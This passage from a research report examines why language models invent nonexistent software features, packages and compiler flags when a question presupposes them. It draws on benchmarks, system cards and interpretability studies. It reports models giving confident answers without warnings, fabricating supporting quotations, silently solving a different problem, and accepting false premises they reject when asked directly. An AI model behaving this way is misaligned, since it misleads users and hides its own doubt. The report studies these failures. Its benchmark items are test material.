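Unlike the requests in most of those studies, some questions name a feature that does not exist, usually without the user realizing it. Someone who asks "How do I turn on the stabilizer in this editor?" assumes that the editor has a stabilizer. Linguists call an assumption built into a sentence a presupposition. If the editor has no stabilizer, the question contains a false presupposition.

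If the user had asked whether the editor has a stabilizer, the model could have said no. The "how" question has no correct direct answer, because naming any menu implies that the stabilizer is in it. A correct response has to contradict the user, or at least say that the model cannot confirm that the feature exists.

### Why a model might trust the question

A model that contradicted its users by default would usually be wrong, because most of the things people ask about exist. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found a false presupposition in about 13 of the 100 questions from real chatbot conversations that they read for *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. The sample was small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and the questions were not specifically about software. Two earlier collections of natural questions had higher shares, 21%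 and 25%.

A question about a feature is therefore some evidence that the feature exists. In the earlier calculation, about 78 of every 100 obscure video editors had a stabilizer that the training text never mentioned. Suppose that people are three times as likely to ask where the stabilizer is if their editor has one, because they may have seen it in a tutorial. The 78 editors then produce 234 questions for every 22 about the others, so the stabilizer exists in 91% of the cases where someone asks about it. The same assumption raises the probability of the unusual feature from 6% to only 16%, so the model should still doubt that it exists.

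The factor of three is made up, and an exact name is probably stronger evidence than that, because few people type the full name of a compiler option unless they have seen it somewhere. But if they saw it in another model's answer, the name is much weaker evidence.

### A test made of impossible requests

Dasu and colleagues, who proposed the debugger rule for telling bugs from hallucinations, built a test in which trusting the request is nearly always a mistake. They wrote 270 programming requests by hand, each with a short memo explaining the catch. One request asks the model to add the Rust package `serde_ultra` and use it to save data. According to its memo, nobody has ever published a package with that name. The researchers count it as a hallucination if the model uses `serde_ultra`, and as a refusal if the model says the package does not exist and uses the real package `serde` instead.

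The requests fall into three groups:

- Theoretical impossibilities break a known result, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory.
- Plausible nonexistent entities are packages, library members, compiler flags, versions and similar items that sound real but are not.
- The remaining requests include misspelled names, libraries requested in the wrong programming language, and classic problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong.

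A model could do well on most of these by refusing everything, so the researchers added 91 solvable controls, each made by changing one of the impossible requests as little as possible. They then gave all 361 requests to 17 open models with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion weights. Each model answered each request once, for a total of 6,137 answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers with access to the memo. One of the researchers labelled 138 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with 94% of these labels. It identified every refusal and 93% of the hallucinations. The agreement rate is probably slightly too high, because the researcher first labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts but then reviewed every disagreement before settling on the final labels.

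The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of the requests, and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. Together, the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable control requests, so general caution explains little of their refusal rate on the impossible ones.

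### Larger models recognize impossible tasks but not missing packages

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but their advantage was smaller when the request named something that merely did not exist.

| Model size (weights) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
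| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks explain why certain tasks are impossible, so a larger model can learn this from its training text. But the only evidence in that text that `serde_ultra` does not exist is the lack of any mention of it, and the same is true of features that a product lacks.

Dasu and colleagues ran the models of up to 32 billion weights in compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so compression may account for some of the difference between small and large models. Training also matters a good deal. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated on 29% of all impossible requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times larger, hallucinated on 53%. Two models from one family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, had the same overall rate of 46%, and the larger one did no better than the smaller on plausible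 nonexistent entities.

The models accepted a misspelled name for a real package only 14% of the time, but they invented code for a fictional npm package 94% of the time. A misspelled name closely resembles a real one that the model has seen many times and can substitute. A fictional name such as `express-fastrouter` has no obvious correction, and nothing about it looks wrong because it is made of ordinary programming words.

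The rate also depended on where the missing item was supposed to be. It was 87% for Rust packages, 76% for C header files (which list the functions a C library offers), 63% for both Python and Go modules, and 33% for Java APIs. The researchers do not explain the order. The size of npm may be part of the reason, since almost any name could plausibly be there.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a much smaller test, in which a coding model running on a local computer received ten requests that named made-up Python packages. The model used the requested name only once, for `ultrarag`. In three cases it used a similar name, such as `fastyaml` instead of `fastyamlparser`, and in the other six it switched to real packages such as `pdfplumber`. Ten requests to one model can't settle much, but they show that the rates for npm don't apply to every model and language.

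### Invented parts of real software

Some of the requests come closer to invented features than a fictional package does, because they attribute a nonexistent part to software that exists.

One of them asks the model to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, a nonexistent option of `rustc`, the standard Rust compiler. The request fooled 16 of the 17 models. The answer from gpt-oss 120B described the flag as unstable and available only in the "nightly" version of the compiler, and included commands for installing that version and a table of symptoms and fixes. Real `rustc` options that begin with `-Z` do need the nightly version. The model seems to have applied what it had learned about these options to one that does not exist, much as it might assume that an obscure video editor has a stabilizer.

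Another request says that a tech lead wants the user to include `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h` and use its functions to speed up an RSA operation. OpenSSL is a real, widely used cryptography library with a header called `openssl/rsa.h`, so the invented name fits the naming pattern. But the name should raise suspicion because it implies fast factoring, and RSA is secure only as long as nobody can quickly factor the large numbers in its keys. Dasu and colleagues report only the 76% for nonexistent C headers in general, not how the models answered this request.

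The models also accepted invented capabilities. One request relied on Intel-compatible processors writing 64 bytes to memory in a single indivisible step that every core sees at once. The processors do not guarantee this, but 16 of the 17 models accepted the premise. One of them, gpt-oss 120B, supported it with a made-up quotation from Intel's manual. In a similar case, MiniMax-M3 credited Microsoft with a fictional package for cleaning up web input. Invented supporting details like these can do more harm than the invented feature, because they discourage the user from checking.

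MiniMax-M3 also invented two Java standard library methods, `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` and `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`, on a solvable control. The task asked for a system that keeps several computers in agreement and named neither method, so a false presupposition can't have caused the error. Both names closely resemble real methods, `CompletableFuture.delayedExecutor` and `ExecutorService.shutdownNow`. The model apparently combined familiar pieces, as it might on any ordinary task.

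Among the 17 models, those that hallucinated more on the impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on the controls (correlation 0.64). Dasu and colleagues conclude that their test measures a general tendency to fabricate, not just susceptibility to trick questions. But the controls produced far fewer hallucinations, at about 5% of answers, so a false presupposition seems to make an existing tendency much more visible.

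### Doubting the feature and writing the code anyway

About two-thirds of the hallucinated answers gave the user no warning. Another 13% solved a different problem from the one requested, without telling the user. About 19% were what Dasu and colleagues call hedged compliance, in which the answer includes a warning that the package may not exist or that the task may be impossible, followed by code written as if the package existed.

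The researchers count hedged compliance as hallucination because the code still relies on a feature that does not exist. That choice is defensible, but a user who reads the warning is clearly better off than one who gets none. The warning is lost, though, if a programmer copies only the code. Counting these answers separately would lower the hallucination rate from 54% to roughly 44%.

Hedging was more common in better models. It made up 4% of the hallucinations from the two oldest models and 29% of those from the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues think that models learn to notice a suspicious request before they learn to act on that suspicion. This would fit the earlier finding that a model's internal activity can differ between made-up and real names even when the model answers anyway. But the trend across all 17 models is weak enough that it could be chance, and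 the judge and the human labeller agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases they compared.

Longer deliberation did not reliably help. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 28 of the 361 requests, it used its whole output limit on reasoning and never answered, and eight of those requests were solvable. When the researchers raised the limit eightfold and tried the 28 again, the model answered all but five.

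### How the wording changes the answer

Dasu and colleagues placed each request in one of ten settings, six of which appear in the table.

| How the request begins | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| The user needs an example for internal documentation | 64% |
| The user's team is modernizing a service | 63% |
| A tech lead asked for it | 56% |
| The user is on a deadline | 52% |
| The user has a quick question | 44% |
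| The user is learning the language | 43% |

All six settings presuppose the missing item equally, but they differ in how settled the matter sounds. People write internal documentation for packages they have already chosen, whereas a learner may well be confused. If a model treats the request as evidence that the item exists, a request from a documentation writer is stronger evidence than one from a learner. Pressure from a boss or a deadline had a smaller effect, although one might have expected it to matter most.

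The true gap between documentation and the two kinds of question, measured at 21 percentage points, could be anywhere from 8 to 34. Each request also appeared in only one setting, so the documentation setting may have received harder requests by chance. The order stayed the same when the researchers allowed for differences between the 24 categories of request, but giving every request in all ten settings would be a better test.

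Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in results, compared with 15% for differences between models. Of the 270 impossible requests, 33 fooled at least 16 models and ten fooled none.

Wording has a similar effect outside programming. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of presupposition. The lowest level asks neutrally about the claim, and the highest demands an article that supports it with citations. Models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% at the highest level.

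Part of that increase may come from the task rather than the presupposition. A model that writes a one-sided article is following an instruction, and it might contradict the same claim in conversation. The documentation setting in the programming test has the same problem, since there too the model is told to write something for others to read.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim, and found that the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning in 57% of them. Yet reasoning models tended to sound more confident in their answers than the same models did with reasoning turned off. Unlike the doubt in hedged compliance, which the user sees in the answer, doubt that stays in the reasoning may never reach the user.

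### Misspelled, fake and recent libraries

In the test by Dasu and colleagues, users ask for things the researchers designed to be impossible. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Library Hallucinations in LLMs*, started with programmers' own language, collecting descriptions such as "lightweight" and "modern" from their forums and adding them to coding requests. They also planted mistakes in requests, from misspellings to completely fake names. They tested six models, including two small closed ones from OpenAI, and measured invented libraries separately from invented members of real libraries.

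The results for library names show the same contrast between misspelled and fictional names. When a request misspelled a name by one character, such as `panfas` for `pandas`, GPT-5-mini used the wrong name in up to 26% of tasks. It accepted entirely fake names in up to 99%. These are worst cases, not averages, but they show that a closed model can be as easy to mislead as the open ones.

A request can also cause a model to invent something without naming anything false. Asking for a library "from 2025" caused GPT-4o-mini to invent one in up to 84.74% of tasks, although a summary of the study also gives 53.79% for the same model and phrase. The request presupposes that a suitable library from that year exists and appears in the model's training data. The training data may include several older libraries that would do the job, but the date rules them out. Similarly, a user who asks for "the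 new export options" in a familiar program may be steering the model away from the options in its training data, though nobody appears to have tested this with menus.

### Asking whether it exists and asking how it works

If a model denies that a feature exists when asked directly but explains how to use it when the question assumes it exists, the wording must be part of the problem. *PhantomBench* tests this with invented terms and names from fields other than software. It recombines words from real terms into phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry" and keeps only those that never appear in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text.

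Six small open models treated an invented concept as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger closed model, the rates for invented technical terms were 2.83% and 35%.

The presupposition only partly explains the fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in only 2.26% of its answers when asked when an invented term had originated, even though that question also assumes the term exists. For invented names of events, works and places, the rate was about 29% whether the question asked about existence or meaning. *PhantomBench* suggests that open-ended questions lead to more fabrication because many different answers would sound right. By the same reasoning, asking "What does this setting do?" about software might be riskier than asking "Which version introduced it?", but this is an inference.

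A model that says "no" when asked directly whether a feature exists may not know that it doesn't. It may just tend to reject whatever it is asked to check. Wang and colleagues extracted presuppositions from questions and asked models to judge whether each was true. On questions built from Wikidata, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 92% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 74% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Several smaller models accepted even fewer true ones. A model with this tendency will score well on nonexistent features, so a fair test also has to ask about features that exist.

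This affects how to read a test Anthropic runs on its models, described in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the company's pre-release tests. Each false premise appears both in a direct question about whether something exists and in a question about how people usually apply it. A model scores only if it rejects the premise both times. Anthropic calls it dishonest for a model to reject a premise when asked directly and then go along with it, because the model "is accepting something it knows to be false". That is fair if the direct answer reflects knowledge, but a model that rejects the premise out of a habit of saying no is inconsistent, not necessarily dishonest.

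### What is known about closed models

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that test, followed by Mythos 5, ahead of both Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. For an earlier system card, *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists scores of 80% for Mythos Preview, 76% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, so even Mythos Preview failed on one false premise in five. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, include no section on false premises.

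Peter Gostev's BullshitBench compares models from different companies. Its second version has 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense, in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, a site that compares models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the premise in 91% of cases, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in 48% each, and GPT-4o-mini in 2%. Extended reasoning made the results worse for several model families, whereas in the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning made models slightly more accurate overall.

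Three models graded the answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came first. The graders agreed about 80% of the time, and averaging their verdicts limits the effect of any model favouring its own answers. The larger problem is that a nonsensical question differs from a sensible question about a missing feature. Only some of the questions resemble the stabilizer example, such as the type Kew lists as a "plausible nonexistent framework" in *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?*.

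All of these closed models have newer successors, and the programming test that comes closest to invented features included only open models. That test also used fixed phrasing and took a single answer per request, so the 54% figure applies only to its set of traps. If only about 13% of real questions contain a false presupposition, and many of those are easier to spot than `-Zsecure-runtime`, everyday users will meet such failures much less often. But a user who asks about a missing feature is in much the same position as the users in the test, and does not know that the question contains a trap.

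## Does this failure work differently inside the model from other confabulation?

A model that invents a stabilization feature for a video editor and a model that names the wrong father for a real person both give plausible but unsupported answers. The two errors may have the same cause inside the model, or they may only look alike to the user. Researchers have studied in some detail how models recall facts about people and places, but they have hardly looked inside a model while it invents a software feature, so most explanations of the software errors are inferred from research on other subjects.

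### How a model recalls a fact

A language model consists of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes how these parts work together to recall a fact. Suppose that the model has to complete the sentence "The Colosseum is in the country of":

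1. Early layers, mainly through their feed-forward networks, enrich the representation of the name "The Colosseum" with many facts, such as that the building is ancient and stands in Rome.
2. Middle layers carry information to the last token, first from the words "is in the country of" and then from the enriched name.
3. Upper layers extract the fact that the sentence asks for, usually with attention heads, and the model writes "Italy".

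Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at how the answer emerges at the last token. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, using 106 sentences of ten kinds, such as which sport an athlete plays or which company makes a product. A model gives every possible next token a score before it calculates probabilities, and that score is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and feed-forward networks. The researchers measured the contributions and found four sources:

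- Subject heads take facts from the name, whatever the sentence asks for. One promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" even when the sentence asks for Jordan's country.
- Relation heads read the rest of the sentence and promote many typical answers, such as a whole range of sports, whoever the athlete is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward networks at the last token also promote typical answers, without favouring the correct one.

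Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward networks 30%. Most of these sources could not have produced the correct answer alone. It scores highest because it is both a fact about the subject and a typical answer to the question, so every source adds to its score.

Here is a made-up example of how this adding could affect an answer about software. Suppose a user asks which menu in an editor contains the stabilizer, and the question alone gives the Effects menu 3 points, the Clip menu 2 and the Tools menu 1. To get probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the model has also stored the fact that this editor's stabilizer is in the Tools menu, that fact might add 4 points to Tools.

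| Menu | Score from the question alone | Probability | Score with the fact added | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 3 | 67% | 3 | 11% |
| Clip | 2 | 24% | 2 | 4% |
| Tools | 1 | 9% | 5 | 84% |

When the model lacks the fact, the typical answers keep their points and the model names the Effects menu. The points can add up to that answer even if the product has no stabilizer.

### Do relation heads hold a category prior?

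Relation heads resemble a category prior because they promote typical answers regardless of the subject. Each head favours some answers over others, and these preferences hardly vary between subjects. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues copied the outputs of the five most important relation heads from a sentence about one athlete into a sentence about another. On average, the model did no worse. When they did the same with places and countries, one of their two measures fell slightly.

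A relation head is similar to a category prior, but it promotes typical answers to a question rather than typical features of a kind of product. In practice these may often be the same, because a question about steadying shaky footage already implies a video editor.

One of the ten kinds of sentence did concern products, for example by asking which company makes Windows 10. According to Chughtai and colleagues' loss figures, removing the relation heads' direct contribution cut the typical probability of the correct company from about 47% to less than 1%. Removing the subject heads' contribution cut it to about 20%. But for sentences about the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads' contribution made little difference. How much each source contributes therefore varies a lot with the question, and nobody has measured it for questions about a product's features.

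Chughtai and colleagues also warn against assuming that larger models work the same way. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it drew only on the words after the name. Other heads had already copied information about the athlete into those words. When they blocked that copying, the head promoted the same sports whichever athlete was named. They expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, and current assistants are much larger than either of these models.

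### False answers that look like recall

If correct and false answers came from different processes, a detector could tell them apart from the model's internal activity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this works for only some false answers. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, with 12,293 questions for each model.

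For every false answer, they blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning one that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the person. Otherwise they called it an unassociated hallucination.

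Their introductory example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The two names often appear together in the model's training data, and the model wrongly uses that connection to answer where he was born. An unassociated hallucination might be the claim that Brenda Johnston, a person the model has no information about, was born in Portland.

| | Associated | Unassociated |
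|---|---|---|
| False answers from Llama 3 8B | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| False answers from Mistral 7B | 1,284 | 7,655 |
| Detection score, Llama | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Detection score, Mistral | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Refusals after training on the same kind of error, Llama | 33% | 82% |
| Share of Llama's answers about the least popular people | 1% | 94% |
| Share of Llama's answers about the most popular people | 14% | 34% |

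The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The detectors used the model's internal activity, the probability of the answer or the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. They detected unassociated hallucinations fairly reliably, but some did no better than chance on associated ones.

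Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, and only incidentally whether the answer is true. Associated hallucinations and correct answers showed similarly strong representations of the name and flow of information from it. Their last-token representations also overlapped almost completely, while unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster.

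This overlap limits how well a model can learn when to refuse. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. Training on associated hallucinations worked little better. Llama then refused 33% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

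Part of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They set the threshold at the average for correct answers, so the associated group contains only errors that depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Detectors that rely on the same dependence were bound to struggle with that group. The researchers acknowledge this for the flow of attention, but they also disrupted the representations of the name and of the last token. Both mattered for associated hallucinations much as they did for correct answers, which is evidence of a similar process that depends less on how the errors were sorted.

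### Three routes to an invented feature

The experiments suggest at least three ways for a model to arrive at a stabilizer that an editor does not have:

- The question alone promotes a typical answer, whatever the product.
- The product's name activates what the model has learned about video editors, and this includes a stabilizer.
- The name activates something real about this product, which the model misapplies. For example, a popular plug-in might add a stabilizer to a famous editor, and the model might describe its command as built in.

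Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, provide evidence that the question matters. They asked four models about made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as which country a landmark is in or who runs a company. A model should refuse all such questions. The researchers also measured how well one simple formula could convert a real subject's representation into the representation of its answer:

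answer ≈ W × subject + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a constant, and both are the same for every subject of a relation. The better the formula fitted real subjects, the more often the models invented answers for made-up ones. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in the four models, and the correlation was also 0.58 in a much larger model with 123 billion weights.

This result fits the idea that some questions come with a ready-made answer, but it doesn't isolate the question's contribution. The constant b is the same for every subject, so it resembles a relation head. The other term uses the subject's representation, which may contain its category. Lu and colleagues did not separate the two terms, and they note that only an intervention inside the model could show that the formula describes a cause.

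In a test about real subjects, one model answered Nike when asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a mount for camera flashes. The word "shoe" probably suggested that answer. Software names often contain ordinary words too, so part of a name can suggest a category or a feature even when the model knows nothing about the product.

The other two routes resemble errors that *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found in small models trained on random facts. The researchers gave each model 16 facts to learn about each of 4,096 subjects, but deliberately too little capacity to store them all. Between 78% and 84% of the errors were facts about the right subject that answered a different question, as in the example of Obama and Chicago. A much smaller group were mostly facts about another subject with a similar representation.

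Borrowing a fact from a similar subject is the error most like crediting one video editor with another's stabilizer. It was rare in this experiment, but the facts were random and had no categories, so subjects were similar only by chance. Real products of the same kind share many features and may have much more similar representations, as the invented things in Sobotka and colleagues' family tree did. Models could therefore make this error much more often about software.

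Ravfogel and colleagues also found that, in five ordinary language models, simple formulas could extract facts about companies, films and programming languages from the models' internal representations of those names. This makes it more plausible that a program's name activates information about its features, but they did not test application software or cases where a model invents an answer.

### Why blocking the name cannot settle the matter

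Blocking attention to the product's name would help to identify inventions that come from the question alone, because removing the name should hardly change them. But the test measures only how much the name contributes, so it would not show whether the model borrowed a feature from the product's category or misapplied a fact about the product. Both errors depend on information that passes from the name to the last token, so blocking the name would remove both, and the test would label both associated hallucinations.

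The result can also depend on how the question is worded. If a user calls a product "the video editor" before naming it, the model can get the category from that phrase. Blocking only the name would then leave the category prior in place, so the same invented feature could change from associated to unassociated.

If software followed the pattern for people, the answer would also depend on how well known the product is. Associated hallucinations made up 29% of Llama's false answers about the most popular people, but only about 1% of those about the least popular. Most inventions about obscure programs would then come from the question, and a larger share of those about famous programs would look like recall. However, this analogy may understate the role of the name, because knowing what kind of program something is reveals far more about its features than knowing what kind of person someone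 is reveals about their father's name.

### Biographies, citations and copied falsehoods

The same difference affects how uncertain an invented answer looks. When a model hasn't learned who someone's father was, it spreads its probability over many possible names. Cheang and colleagues found this wide spread in unassociated hallucinations. They also tested a detector that samples five answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. It scored 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and about 0.62 on associated ones.

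A question about a stabilizer has far fewer plausible answers. The model might choose the Effects menu every time, even if the product's name has no effect on its answer, so the invention would look as confident and consistent as a fact. Spracklen and colleagues saw some invented package names recur in run after run, which is consistent with this explanation. Detectors that work well on invented biographies may therefore fail on invented features, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

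Invented citations can be of either type. A model that credits Karpathy with a famous paper by other people has wrongly joined two real things, as has a model that attributes an ordinary stabilizer to an editor that lacks one. A citation to a paper that nobody wrote introduces something that doesn't exist, and so does a call to `np.linear_regression`. *HAD* (2025), which classifies hallucinations, similarly separates fabrications that introduce a nonexistent thing from those that don't. By that standard, a function with a made-up name is more like a nonexistent paper than like a missing menu item.

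Lu and colleagues found that when a relation fitted their formula well, the models' false answers were more often real things of the right kind, such as an actual constellation. When a relation fitted poorly, such as a person's father, the models often made up people who do not exist. Similarly, models may be more likely to give a real but wrong command when asked about common menu commands, and to make up a name when asked about a library's obscure functions. This is a guess, since the 15 relations with made-up subjects did not include software features.

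A copied falsehood probably differs most from an invention. If ChatGPT learned from YouTube tutorials that OpenCage could locate phones, it was recalling a false claim from its training text. Blocking the name "OpenCage" should then change the answer a great deal, and the model's internal activity should look like ordinary recall. A detector that looks for weak recall would be unlikely to catch the error.

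### The case for a shared mechanism

The mechanisms that produce an invented feature are also part of ordinary recall. Relation heads promote typical answers even when the model answers correctly, and subject heads routinely bring up irrelevant facts. The model invents a feature when it has no specific fact to outweigh them and answers anyway.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (*Toward a Gricean Retreat*, 2026) found the same failure across different subjects. They tested the Pythia family of open models on eight relations involving people, companies, products and skills. They replaced real names with made-up ones and checked that these rarely appeared in a copy of the models' training data. In models with more than 2 billion weights, a simple classifier could generally distinguish real names from made-up ones with a score above 0.9. Another classifier could predict whether the model was about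 to give a specific or a general answer.

The models still preferred specific answers, even for made-up names and even when the researchers offered them a correct general alternative. For example, a person who doesn't know where a cyclist was born can say "in his home country". The equivalent for software is saying that most video editors have a stabilizer. The Pythia models had not been trained as assistants, so the result concerns habits a model acquires in pre-training.

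### The case for a distinct mechanism

Code provides the most direct reason to suspect a difference. *From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026), a plan for doctoral research, points out that models trained on billions of lines of Python never make syntax errors but routinely refer to attributes an object does not have. It proposes to test whether knowledge of syntax and knowledge of attributes depend on different circuits, and describes such analysis of code models as "virtually absent".

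An early result from two small code models is that the choice between `cv2` and `opencv`, two names for the same library, depended on the surrounding context and did not come from missing knowledge. The experiments on nonexistent attributes are still to come. The contrast between syntax and attributes also has a simpler explanation. A single learning process would master syntax first, because every Python program follows the same syntax, while any one library's attributes appear in relatively few programs.

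*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying what happens inside a model when it invents a menu item. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list, most often an element with a name like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". On a car dealer's site, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked "Shop".

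The researchers think that the model had committed to a strategy that did not suit the site. A category prior could also explain the choice, since many shopping sites have a search box, but they did not test whether the kind of site mattered. Unlike in the stabilizer example, the model had the correct options in front of it, so it did not need to remember anything about the site.

A classifier could predict these inventions with a score of 0.80 before the model wrote any tokens. Steering the model's activity removed up to 85% of them, but it also made 7% of valid actions invalid. Much of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same options as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The classifier had apparently learned something about the format as well as the tendency to invent.

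Aghzal and colleagues could not trace the error to a few components. Earlier research had reduced some hallucinations by weakening particular feed-forward networks and strengthening attention heads. When Aghzal and colleagues tried this, the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented page elements and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. This could mean that invented page elements have a different cause from false facts about people. But the prompts were also much longer than a single factual sentence and changed after every action, and Aghzal and colleagues attribute the difficulty to such properties of agents.

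Other confabulation may not be a single process either. *HalluSAE* (2026) identifies separate internal patterns behind different kinds of false answers, such as confusing two entities or changing a number. If confabulation does involve several processes, an invented menu item might share its cause with one kind of false biography but not another.

Invented software features seem more likely to come from the same recall process as other confabulations than from one specific to software. Ordinary recall can account for all three routes, and no experiment has required another explanation. But this conclusion is weak, because hardly anyone has done an experiment that could have found a difference.

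### Differences that come from the setting

Software also differs from biography in ways that could produce different error rates even if the model worked identically on both. For example, software names follow more regular patterns. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a model that imports a nonexistent package called `quickplot` alongside matplotlib, a real library for drawing charts. A made-up name for someone's father could look just as plausible as `quickplot`, but there would be many more plausible alternatives to it.

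Facts about software change faster than most facts about people. A model that learned where a command was in last year's version may recall that location accurately and still give a wrong answer today. The internal process would be ordinary recall, although evaluators might count the answer as a hallucination.

Invented packages, at least, are also easier to check than claims about an obscure person's parents, which may take a search through archives to confirm. This makes inventions easier for researchers to spot, but it doesn't make them more common or affect how a model without access to the package registry produces them.

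To test whether a separate mechanism produces invented software features, researchers would need to compare software questions with questions about people, matched for how familiar the subject is and how many plausible answers there are. If the internal differences disappeared after matching, those two factors would explain them better than a separate mechanism would.

### Swapping one product for another

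Researchers could distinguish the three routes by replacing the model's internal representation of one product with its representation of another. They would start with an open model that claims a video editor has a stabilizer, and check that the claim is false and does not appear in the training data. Then they would run the model on a question about a second video editor, copy the internal activity at that editor's name, and use it to replace the activity at the first editor's name. They would repeat this with an audio editor, checking each time whether the model still claims there is a stabilizer.

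| Source of the false claim | After blocking the name | After inserting another video editor | After inserting an audio editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The product's category | Weakens | Survives | Weakens |
| A misapplied fact about the product | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

The second video editor needs careful selection, because if the model has learned that this editor has a stabilizer, the claim could survive the swap for that reason and not because of the category. One solution is to insert the average activity for many video editors, which should preserve what they share while blurring individual details. All the products should also be about equally familiar to the model, or the swap might affect entity recognition and trigger a refusal. Measuring the probability of the stabilizer claim directly would avoid relying on whether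 the model answers.

The layer chosen for the swap matters because information moves as the model processes the question. *Context Is King* (2026) used such swaps to study questions about which item comes next in an order. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, inserting another item's activity changed the answer even when it was inserted at a neighbouring token. Nearly halfway through, the swap worked only at the item's own position, and by about 70% of the way through, the answer was already fixed. For software, researchers would need to try a range of layers. They should also mention the product only once in the prompt, since the model could otherwise recover the original name from another mention.

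A claim might also weaken just because the swap disrupts the model. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) includes two useful controls for this in its experiments on false answers: inserting activity from an unrelated question, and inserting activity from another false answer to the same question. If either control changed the software claim as much as the audio editor swap did, the result would be weak evidence about categories.

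No published study appears to have done this with invented software features. A simpler version is to replace the product's name in the question and compare the answers, which needs no access to the model's internal activity and so would work with closed models. That would show whether the name matters, but it could not locate the category information inside the model or test an average video editor that has no name.

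## What reduces invented features, and what does it cost?

Researchers can test ways to prevent invented features without first working out what happens inside the model. The most direct is to retrieve the product's documentation for the model, which leaves it less to guess.

### Giving the model documentation before it answers

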